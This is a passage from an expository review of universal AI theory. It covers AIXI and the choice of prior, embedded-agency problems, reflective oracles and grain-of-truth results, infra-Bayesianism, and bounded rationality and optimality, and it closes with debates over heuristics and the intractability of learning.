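Bennett proved that, in his framework, choosing the weakest hypothesis is necessary and sufficient for the best performance, while choosing the shortest is neither. In an experiment, choosing the weakest hypothesis did substantially better than choosing the shortest. He used description length in place of compression because it was the closest measure that didn't depend on an arbitrary interpreter. The experiment is evidence against relying on the single shortest description, but it doesn't directly test the universal prior, which would keep both cup rules and weigh their predictions.

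Simple hypotheses do tend to work well in practice. Bennett's explanation is that a system with limited memory can't give everything a short name. If natural selection or some other process favours systems that predict well, short names should go to concepts useful in many situations. "Cup" is shorter than "kitchen cup" for this reason. Simplicity would then be a sign of weakness in languages that have adapted to the world, but not in invented ones.

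The no free lunch theorems still apply to Bennett's alternative. If bedroom cups were as likely to belong on a shelf as in the cupboard, the broader rule would be no better than guessing. How many cases a hypothesis covers also depends on the vocabulary. Bennett answers that the agent's body and the laws of physics determine the vocabulary, so nobody has to choose it. That may be true of an existing agent, but an engineer using his theory to design one still has to decide how to describe the body and the task.

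### How a defender of the universal prior can reply

Leike and Hutter agree that their bad languages are unnatural. The dogmatic one has "stay in the hall" built into it, and nobody would choose such a language by accident. But nobody has satisfactorily defined what makes a language natural. Requiring a short interpreter in some reference language only moves the problem to the choice of reference language. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by imagining random switches between languages, with shorter interpreters making a switch more likely. He looked for probabilities that would stay the same as the switching went on, but none exist.

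Still, the existence of bad languages doesn't show that ordinary ones are bad. Nobody seems to have shown that AIXI would get stuck if it used an ordinary programming language. But Leike and Hutter couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't, even for simple classes of environments, without further assumptions about the language.

A defender can also accept that the theory is relative to a choice of prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. It is reasonable to ask only that such an algorithm do as well as possible given the model. AIXI still succeeds by this standard, since it makes the best possible use of whatever prior it has. But the formula then specifies a different agent for each language used to define the prior, and the choice of language has to come from outside the theory. This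 claim is weaker than Hutter's, but it may be the strongest that anyone can defend.

Another option is to make the agent explore more, as in Lattimore's variant, BayesExp. Whatever language it uses, BayesExp eventually performs about as well, on average over time, as the best policy from its current position. As with AIQI, this standard ignores any trap that the agent has already fallen into. BayesExp also has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

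Finally, a defender can rely on experience from before the agent makes its own decisions. If an operator once drove the robot out of the hall and it then received any reward, that would refute ν, because ν allows no reward after leaving. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a predictor on large amounts of data, which relies on experience in a similar way. Such training should make many bad priors harmless, but it can't rule them all out. Another language could favour an environment in which the punishment starts only after the operator has gone, and nothing in training would count against that environment.

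## What goes wrong when the agent is part of its environment?

A dogmatic prior traps an agent by giving too little weight to the true environment. The problem can be worse for an agent that is physically part of its environment, because its hypotheses may not include the true environment at all. AIXI avoids this only because Hutter's formula treats agent and environment as separate systems that exchange nothing but actions, observations and rewards.

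Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare an agent that is separate from its environment to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to worry that the game will alter the player's brain. The paper calls such agents dualistic. An embedded agent, such as a person, an animal or a robot, is part of the world it reasons about.

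### How physical agents break the separation

The household robot's computer is much smaller than the world. It couldn't hold a complete model of even the house, because the house contains the computer, so the model would have to include a full copy of itself.

The house can also alter the robot. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best available action until its last step, whatever happens before then. AIXI can consider programs in which its actions stop having any effect, but it would have to learn that their effect depends on the computer in the robot's chest. The first clear evidence might come only when a bucket of water destroys that computer, too late for AIXI to use it.

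The robot's owner may also buy a second one. Two robots with the same software and similar experience tend to make the same choices, so it is unclear what each one controls. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one such robot should act as if its decisions controlled both.

"Embedded Agency" divides the resulting problems into four areas, which it treats as aspects of a single problem. Decision theory has to explain what it means to choose the best action when the choice is a fact about the world. Embedded world-models have to fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation concerns an agent's successors. For example, a robot that upgrades its own software has to judge whether a more capable version will still pursue its goals. Subsystem alignment concerns an agent's own parts, since a module that the robot creates to save electricity might work against the robot by keeping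 it on its charger.

The "five-and-ten problem" shows how an agent that can reason about itself may fail at a trivial decision. The agent knows its own program and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

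This agent always takes the five if it has enough time to search. Let S be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the five. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the five.

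More experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent never takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant consider making it take unexpected actions now and then, which often helps but can mislead the agent. For example, an applicant for a security guard job might find that a single unpredictable theft goes unpunished, but a settled policy of stealing would still be a bad idea if the interviewer judges character well.

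### A world to which AIXI gives no probability

The second area is world-models, where AIXI itself fails. Its guarantees rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, but this excludes any environment that contains AIXI, because no program can simulate AIXI.

No program can reproduce AIXI in general, because AIXI learns to predict every opponent that runs on a computer, and no program can do that. The game of matching pennies shows why. Two robots each switch a lamp on or off at the same moment, over and over. The first robot wins a round if the lamps match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first robot ran a program that could learn to predict every computable opponent. The second robot could run the same program, work out which setting the first will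 choose, and choose the other. The first robot's prediction would then be wrong in every round, although its opponent is only another program.

If both robots run AIXI, each robot's environment consists of the game and the other robot. Each robot considers only environments that a program can describe, but no program describes what an AIXI agent would do in every situation. Each robot therefore gives its true environment a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero.

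AIXI still has its guarantee on log loss, which, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, doesn't require the world to be computable. If the second robot fell into a simple routine, such as always leaving its lamp on, the first would learn the routine. But without realizability, an agent's beliefs may never settle, its probabilities may not match how often things happen, and it may get causes wrong.

A simpler robot shows how beliefs can fail to settle. Suppose a lamp is on at random on 50% of mornings, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, 40% and 60%. Each morning with the lamp on multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each morning with it off divides them by 1.5. After 100 mornings, it would be ordinary for "on" or "off" to lead by ten, which would make the robot favour one false hypothesis over the other by about 58 to 1. The lead will keep reversing forever, and so will the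 odds. Yet if the robot started with even odds, its total loss would never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit.

Nobody knows whether AIXI would act well in a world outside its hypotheses, because the existing results about its actions all assume realizability.

### Finding a class that contains its own best players

In game theory, an agent's prior has a grain of truth if it assigns a positive probability to what the other players actually do. This is easy to arrange for a short list of policies. Suppose two flats share a landing, and each flat's robot decides every evening whether to clean it. The table shows the first robot's rewards, and the second robot's rewards mirror them.

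| | Second robot cleans | Second robot doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First robot cleans | 3 | 0 |
| First robot doesn't | 5 | 1 |

This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each robot does better on any given evening by not cleaning, but both do better if both clean than if neither does. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a list of policies. Under most of them, a robot cleans until some fixed evening or until the other robot fails to clean, whichever comes first, and then never cleans again. The list also includes a policy with no fixed evening, under which the robot stops only if the other fails to clean. If a robot believes that its neighbour follows one of these policies, its best response is to clean until it expects the neighbour to stop soon, and then stop for good. That response is also on the list, so two such robots can each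 hold beliefs that include the other's actual policy.

This fails if the list also includes "tit-for-tat", a policy of cleaning on the first evening and then copying what the neighbour did the evening before. If the neighbour might be playing tit-for-tat, a robot's best response can be to skip one evening and then clean again to see whether the neighbour resumes cleaning. No policy on the list does that, so the list no longer contains the best response. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

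Their solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Self-AIXI and AIQI also rely on. The oracle takes a program, an input and a number p, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above or below p. The program may call the same oracle while it runs, so it could check whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the less likely one, which would contradict the oracle's answer. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random, with equal chances. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. If a program might run forever without an output, the oracle can treat it as though it had produced an output.

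Every program that can consult the oracle then counts as a possible environment. Leike and colleagues proved that this class contains all computable policies and the best responses to any reasonable prior over the class. Two agents of this kind can therefore each have a true hypothesis about the other. The researchers also showed that one such oracle is limit-computable, so a computer can approximate it by revising its answers.

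An agent with a true hypothesis can still play badly. Suppose two of these agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first repeats on, on, off, and the second always chooses on. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three, though either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Leike and colleagues showed that they may continue this way forever if each has a dogmatic prior that leads it to expect zero reward for any change. An agent can avoid this by using Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, then acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. If every agent does this, the probability that each is playing nearly its best response to the others approaches 100%.

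Players who know the rules and see each other's moves don't need Thompson sampling. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players, if they have a grain of truth, will come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. In their 2016 paper, Leike and colleagues suggested that their class met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but they didn't state this quite correctly or prove it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* corrects the claim and proves it.

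If each robot tried to work out the other's move by running its program, the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and neither would finish. The oracle prevents this regress by fixing one consistent set of answers, so all the players have to share it. Real agents have no shared oracle, and two robots that approximated different oracles might not agree. The agents also need unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself. But they consider the reflective version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underrated, and they note that researchers know a better way to approximate it than to approximate AIXI itself.

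### Agents that predict themselves

A more direct way to put AIXI inside the world is to use the same programs to explain everything in its history, including its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Many researchers had assumed it would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

Suppose the robot gets a reward at each step when it presses a button, and none when it doesn't. Few environments are simpler, and AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this one quickly. But Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of presses, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on the rule. That mixture weights programs by how well they explain both the presses and the rewards, and the presses in these sequences follow no computable pattern.

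The result is limited because an adversary chooses the presses. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. The rescaled mixture can learn any deterministic environment, but whether rescaling also works for environments with randomness is an open question.

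*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper by a group mostly at Google, combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves. They predict their own actions along with everything else, so what they learn about themselves can be evidence about other agents.

The universal prior makes this kind of reasoning more likely. Suppose a program for the robot's behaviour takes 1,000 bits. Adding a second robot with an unrelated program of the same length takes another 1,000 bits, but adding a copy takes only a short instruction to run the first program twice. If that instruction takes 20 bits, the prior favours the two copies over any particular unrelated pair by a factor of 2⁹⁸⁰. The paper proves that, under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment.

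Suppose the two robots on the landing are identical and will meet for one evening only. A robot gets a higher reward by not cleaning, whatever its neighbour does, so standard game theory recommends that neither clean, which leaves each with a reward of 1. A robot that treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do expects both to get 3 if it cleans. This reasoning can favour cleaning even if the robots aren't identical. With the rewards in the table, cleaning has the higher expected reward if the chance that the neighbour will make the same choice is above 5/7, or about 71%.

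This way of choosing, evidential decision theory, is controversial. Its main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what an action causes, and one robot's choice doesn't cause its twin's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential view and defines new equilibria for it. It proves that its agents converge to behavior that is nearly optimal according to each agent's own beliefs. But these beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is sure it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. For that reason alone, it expects going right to end in disaster, so it always goes left.

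### Planning for the worst when every hypothesis is wrong

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of online posts in 2020, takes another approach. It replaces precise hypotheses with vaguer ones, so that at least one of them has a chance of being true. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every observation. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent makes no assumption about which member of the set is right. It chooses the policy with the best worst case:

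max{π} min{μ in the set} V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the reward that policy π can expect in environment μ.

Suppose the robot can cross the hall, which earns 10 points if it doesn't slip and loses 20 if it does, or take a longer route that always earns 1. It believes its chance of slipping is between 10% and 40%, but it can't narrow that range because the neighbour's robot sometimes mops the floor. Crossing therefore has an expected score between −2 and 7 points. An agent that assumed the midpoint of 25% would expect 2.5 points and cross. An infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst case for crossing, −2, with 1 and takes the longer route.

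This agent doesn't have to model the neighbour's robot. As long as the chance of slipping stays within the range, the agent is guaranteed 1 point, even if the neighbour chooses where to mop each day to cause the most trouble. A hypothesis can also describe one regularity and leave everything else open. For example, a hypothesis could be that the button brings a reward, without specifying when anyone will press it. A world too complex for any of the agent's programs might still satisfy that hypothesis.

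The obvious drawback is excessive caution. If the real chance of slipping is 10%, the robot gives up 6 points every time it avoids the hall. If its hypotheses are so vague that anything could happen, every action has the same worst case and the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Designers therefore still have to choose hypotheses that are vague enough to be true and precise enough to be useful, which is another form of the problem of choosing a prior.

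The approach has produced results about learning, but mostly in simple settings. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among a set of actions with uncertain results, and proves upper and lower limits on how much reward it loses while it learns. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) seeks such limits for a broader class of decisions, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how hard they are to compute. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard methods, though on the measure infra-Bayesian agents are designed for.

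### If the world is always too big

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton drew a more practical conclusion in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They hypothesize that in many problems the agent is vastly smaller than its environment, so it can't observe everything relevant or store the best action for every situation. They don't expect faster computers to close the gap, because better sensors supply more data and other agents get faster computers too.

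If they are right, an agent should keep learning even in a world that never changes, because constant learning makes up for limited memory. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on 50% of turns in the kitchen and 5% in the hall, but the robot can store only one estimate of how often they slip. If it divides its time equally between the rooms and learns until its estimate settles, the estimate will be about 27.5%, which is wrong in both. If it instead keeps updating from its last few dozen turns, and spends several hours in each room at a time, its estimate will be close to the truth for most of the day.

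The big world hypothesis is a claim about which problems matter, and it doesn't hold for every problem. For example, a thermostat's two states are enough for its world. The hypothesis doesn't define an ideal agent, but it suggests judging agents by how much reward they collect with limited resources while they learn, rather than by the policy they would eventually reach, which a small agent may be unable to store.

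### One theory or a family of partial ones?

Genewein and colleagues' description of universal AI as theoretically well understood is fair for the dualistic agent, but the repairs proposed for embedded agents haven't yet produced a single theory to replace it. Reflective AIXI and the agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* both use a weighted mixture of hypotheses and a reflective oracle, but they can imply different ideal behavior. An agent that reasons causally leaves the landing dirty when it faces its twin for one evening, while one that reasons evidentially cleans it, and more computing power wouldn't settle which of them is right.

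Infra-Bayesianism gives up the single weighted average that AIXI's definition of "best" depends on. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with a theory in which the agent is only a string of bits inside the computation that produces the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory measures an agent's intelligence from the position of a designer outside the universe, which no embedded agent can occupy.

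Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory doesn't have to run on a computer to be illuminating, but they argue that embedded agents also face problems of a different kind, which AIXI's idealisation leaves out. A defender of AIXI could reply that every useful theory idealises, and that embedded agents simply approximate the ideal. Reflective oracles are the best evidence for this defence. They solve mutual prediction, one of the omitted problems, while keeping most of Hutter's framework, but they don't help a robot decide whether to trust its own upgrade.

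The claim that a single theory can specify a general agent is therefore much stronger for agents outside the world than for agents inside it. For embedded agents, there are several partial theories, each of which assumes away something that another treats as central. A single theory may still emerge, since they share so much mathematics, but it would have to drop the assumption that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Even a robot whose hypotheses included the correct laws of physics could work out only a tiny part of what those laws imply about the landing.

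## What does limited computation change?

AIXI's formula has no term for the time an agent spends thinking. A robot could run down its battery while it works out whether to clean the landing, and if a theory leaves this out, no robot can produce the behaviour it specifies. The alternative is to include limits on computation in the definition of good behaviour.

### Good enough instead of best

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected to "economic man", who knows every option, can rank every outcome and can compute which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations. He proposed that they set an aspiration level, look at options one at a time, and take the first that meets it, which he called satisficing. Bounded rationality, the broader idea, is rational behaviour within the limits of what an agent knows and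 can compute. Simon treated these limits as part of the decision problem, just as an animal's top speed limits where it can go.

One of his examples is a house sale. Suppose the seller has three days, and each day brings one offer of $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day, the seller has to take whatever offer comes, which is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything less. Reaching the second day is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should refuse anything below $16,000. This policy earns $16,500 on average.

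A seller who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 earns the same average, because on the first day an offer of $16,000 is worth exactly as much as waiting. The aspiration level affects the average. A seller who holds out for $17,000 until the last day averages about $16,310, and one who settles for $13,000 averages about $15,940. Simon derived the general rule for the best price, but using it requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of future offers. A seller without that knowledge can start high and adjust the price after seeing some offers. More generally, he suggested that aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not.

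Satisficing can save a lot of computation. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about 10²⁴ ways. He tried looking for a clearly winning position and then checking the replies that might prevent it. In the two positions he tested, this left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

A simple rule also has to suit its environment, the subject of a sequel Simon published in 1956. In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's account. Suppose the household robot looks for a socket by following the nearest wall. If one wall panel in twenty, at random, has a socket, the robot has a 95% chance of finding one within 60 panels without a map. If the builders put every socket in the same room, the same rule could take the robot past hundreds of bare panels.

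### The best program for a given machine

Satisficing leaves open how high the aspiration level should be, and whether a completely different program would do better. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed a standard that covers both questions. Write M for a machine, L(M) for the finite set of programs it can run, and E for a class of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected value of everything that happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs

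l_opt = arg max{l in L(M)} V(l, M, E)

This formula compares programs, whereas AIXI's compares actions, and V includes whatever happens while a program is still computing. In tournament chess, a program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the best move, but it would lose on time, so it is a bad program by this standard.

Some program always meets the standard, because any finite set of programs has at least one with the highest value. But finding that program is hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian say they do not yet know which of these plays the best chess.

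They could identify the best program for simpler decisions. Suppose a robot has several procedures. Each takes t seconds and recommends an action worth q points, and every second of thinking subtracts c points. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest q − ct. The table applies this rule to three procedures in three situations, using invented numbers.

| Situation | Cost per second | Reflex (0.01 s, worth 5) | Rule of thumb (1 s, worth 8) | Exact planning (60 s, worth 10) |
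|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing its balance | 10 | **4.9** | −2 | −590 |
| Somebody waiting for coffee | 0.1 | 5.0 | **7.9** | 4.0 |
| Scheduling tomorrow's chores | 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.0 | **9.4** |

Exact planning always finds the best action, but the rule of thumb scores higher when somebody is waiting. The result also depends on the computer's speed. On a computer ten times as fast, planning would take six seconds and earn 9.4 points for the coffee, more than the rule of thumb.

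The criterion fits on a single line, but the program it selects for this robot contains three unrelated procedures and some way of switching between them. One theory can therefore specify an ideal agent made of unrelated parts, though the same formula would select a single elegant algorithm if that scored highest. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of the best designs to be "rather arcane", and they agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

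Bounded optimality therefore supports the specification claim, but its formula defines a different agent for each machine and each class of environments. It also leaves open how to choose the prior probabilities of those environments.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into the right bins. It has to sort each letter before the next one arrives, and the arrival times are unpredictable. Engineers had built such a machine with one neural network.

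An uncertain deadline can favour a quick procedure even if there is no penalty for thinking. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure that takes seven seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7 finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it scores 0.21 on average. One that takes five seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5 scores 0.25.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that could choose from 40 networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. It could run several in turn on each letter until the next one arrived, then use the answer from the most accurate network that had finished. If none had finished, it rejected the letter. With letters arriving every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network, on a measure that combined accuracy, rejections and speed. The sequence's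 advantage grew as arrival times became more irregular, because the quick networks gave the sorter an answer to fall back on.

This is modest evidence for combining several procedures. However, the networks were all of one kind, and a single algorithm found the best sequence. It did so before the sorter started, so that computation didn't count against the sorter's performance.

### A standard that allows for faster machines

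Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a small change in the machine can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser version, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here n measures how complex an environment is, V\* is a program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster or given k times as much memory. In other words, the program is on the right lines if all it needs to match every rival in complex environments is a better machine.

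They use this definition to construct one program that can cope with any deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on, until it has to act. Suppose the ideal program for the real deadline takes t seconds. The first long enough deadline on the list is less than 2t, and all the runs up to the end of that one take less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore has an equally good answer in time. If no signal announces the deadline, the program needs an aspiration level to determine when it stops, much as in Simon's account.

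This result is encouraging for people who hope for one design, because a fixed increase in speed makes up for not knowing how long the agent has to think. But the program handles only uncertainty about time, so somebody still has to supply the best program for each deadline.

Limited computation can also change what ideal behaviour is. Suppose the two robots that share a landing know they will meet on exactly 100 evenings. Neither has a reason to clean on the last evening, so neither has a reason to clean on the evening before, and so on back to the first, which means unlimited reasoners never clean. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that shows largely cooperative behaviour can be an equilibrium if each player has a limited number of memory states. Roughly, a robot whose memory is full of the details of their arrangement can't also count down to the last evening. In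 that equilibrium, the limited agents do better than the unlimited ones, which is a problem for a defender of AIXI who says that real agents merely approximate the unlimited ideal.

### One criterion or a toolbox?

Psychologists disagree about whether a criterion like this can explain how people think. In 2020, Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths proposed a research programme based on resource rationality, the idea that minds make the best use of limited computational resources. A researcher lists the strategies a brain could use, specifies how much effort each takes, works out which best balances results and effort, and compares it with what people do.

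For example, suppose each glance at a scene gives a person the right answer 70% of the time. A right answer earns 10 points, and each glance loses 0.5. Someone who trusts one glance expects 6.5 points. Someone who takes three and goes with the majority will be right 78% of the time but expects only 6.3 points after the deductions, so it is rational to decide after one glance.

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of simple rules that each work well in certain environments. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) give the example of a baseball player catching a high ball. The player can watch the ball and adjust running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player will then arrive where the ball comes down, without having calculated the landing point or estimated the wind, spin or distance.

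A supporter of resource rationality could accept this rule as the best balance between accuracy and effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that ignoring information can improve accuracy even when gathering information and computing with it take no time or effort.

Their evidence includes a comparison that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published in 1999. It covered 20 sets of psychological, biological, sociological and economic data, half of them from a textbook on regression. The task was always to judge which of two things ranked higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers compared three methods:

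- Multiple regression used all the available cues, such as a school's writing scores, and estimated how much weight each should get.
- Tallying also used all the cues but weighted them equally.
- Take-the-best checked the cues in order of how reliable each was on its own. It stopped at the first one that differed between the two schools and ignored the rest.

The researchers fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half better than tallying but predicted the second half worse. Take-the-best predicted better than both, averaged across the 20 sets, while using only 2.4 cues per judgement compared with 7.7 for the other two. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

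### Why ignoring information can help

An estimate's error has two sources, bias and variance. Bias is how far the estimate's average across samples is from the true value, and variance measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

Suppose the household robot is estimating how long it takes to clean each of four rooms. The true averages are 9, 10, 10 and 11 minutes, but individual times vary with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The robot can average each room's times separately, which gives unbiased estimates that each depend on only a few measurements. Or it can use one average for all four rooms, which is biased for two of them but varies much less. The table shows the expected squared error, averaged over the rooms.

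| Measurements per room | Separate averages | One average for all rooms | Best weighted mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 1.63 | 1.56 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Ignoring the differences between rooms reduces the error by nearly two-thirds when there are two measurements per room, but almost doubles it when there are 30. Regression resembles the robot that averages each room separately, because it must estimate a weight for every cue. Tallying introduces some bias but has no weights to estimate. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that tallying tends to do well when the cues can predict no more than about half of the variation in the outcome, when there are at most ten cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated.

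Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, conclude that models that optimise can be a misleading way to study people's ability to cope with uncertainty. The last column of the table suggests a reply. The best mix gives a room's own average a weight of only 13% with two measurements, and 69% with 30. An agent that knew how much rooms tend to differ could work out these weights, and would never expect to do worse by using more data. The results therefore count against regression, but not against an ideal Bayesian agent with a good prior. However, an agent often doesn't know how much the rooms differ, and with two measurements the crude rule is nearly as accurate as the best mix.

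### Who picks the tool?

A toolbox is useful only if the agent picks the right tool. A complete account of which tool suits which environment would be a general theory, so a supporter of a single theory can argue that the toolbox is an unfinished version of one. The bounded-optimality formula already defines what the finished version should achieve.

A defender of the toolbox can answer that picking a tool also takes computation. When the robot is losing its balance, spending half a second choosing a procedure loses 5 points, more than the 4.9 the reflex is worth. Russell and Subramanian note that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original decision. A rule for choosing how to choose would also take time. Simon had already argued that the organism making the choice generally doesn't know the costs it would need for such a calculation.

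Bounded optimality avoids an infinite regress because it ranks whole programs, including the part that picks the tools. The best program for the robot would probably send any sign of a fall straight to the reflex. But engineers, evolution or a training process still has to find that program.

Russell and Subramanian expect learning to play a large part in building bounded-optimal agents, and they prove a guarantee for a simple case. Suppose a learning algorithm produces, for each running time, a procedure within 0.02 of the best one available, and estimates the quality of each procedure to within 0.01. With high probability, an agent assembled from these procedures is within 0.04 of the bounded optimum. The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same and that each decision has no effect on later ones, so it falls well short of what a general agent would need.

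The two sides are partly defending different claims. Bounded optimality is a good candidate for specifying an ideal agent, but it doesn't follow that people have the best program for their brains. Resource rationality uses the ideal to explain behaviour, so its explanations depend on what the researcher assumes about the available strategies and the time and effort that thinking takes. With enough freedom in those assumptions, almost any behaviour can count as optimal, so the explanation is persuasive only if independent evidence establishes how much time and effort is involved. The toolbox makes more specific predictions about how people decide, but so far it only partly explains when they use each tool.

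### Is learning human-like intelligence intractable?

If learning has to find the program, the computation that learning requires becomes part of the problem. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that using learning to create systems with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic computer. They infer that AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys".

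Their proof concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. A learner gets examples that pair a situation with something a person did in it, and has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that responds acceptably to new situations more often than chance. Write B for the set of all possible behaviours and B(s) for the acceptable ones in situation s. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n)

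where n is the size of the problem and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. This demand is modest. If two of ten behaviours are acceptable, chance gives 20%, and the program only has to do slightly better. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time either.

The proof then shows that such a learner could solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example pairs a string of bits with one further bit. Either some short, fast program always predicts the further bit, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. One could run the learner on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true. Earlier work by Shuichi Hirahara implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is too.

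Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the meaning of its central term halfway through. The examples first come from human behaviour, but to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the learner has to handle examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it is highly structured. For instance, people playing chess make moves that follow the rules.

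Suppose the household robot learns from its owner's past choices where to put things. If the owner keeps cups in the cupboard and books on the shelf, a few examples are enough. The proof also covers an owner who, unlike a real person, chooses each place by applying a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition. The robot might never find that rule, even though it would fit in a short program.

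Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, which neural networks learned to do years ago, or even learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below a threshold. Like an argument from the no free lunch theorems, the proof shows that no learner can cope with every possible problem, which leaves open whether one can cope with the problems we actually face. A Dutch report of a talk by van Rooij, in Neerlandistiek (2024), gives a more careful version of the result. In that version, learning is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm) "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but practical learning systems do make such assumptions.

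Somebody could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, including hash functions, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the intermediate steps. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key used to encrypt a message, a learner's failure to predict the result is unsurprising and reveals little about intelligence.

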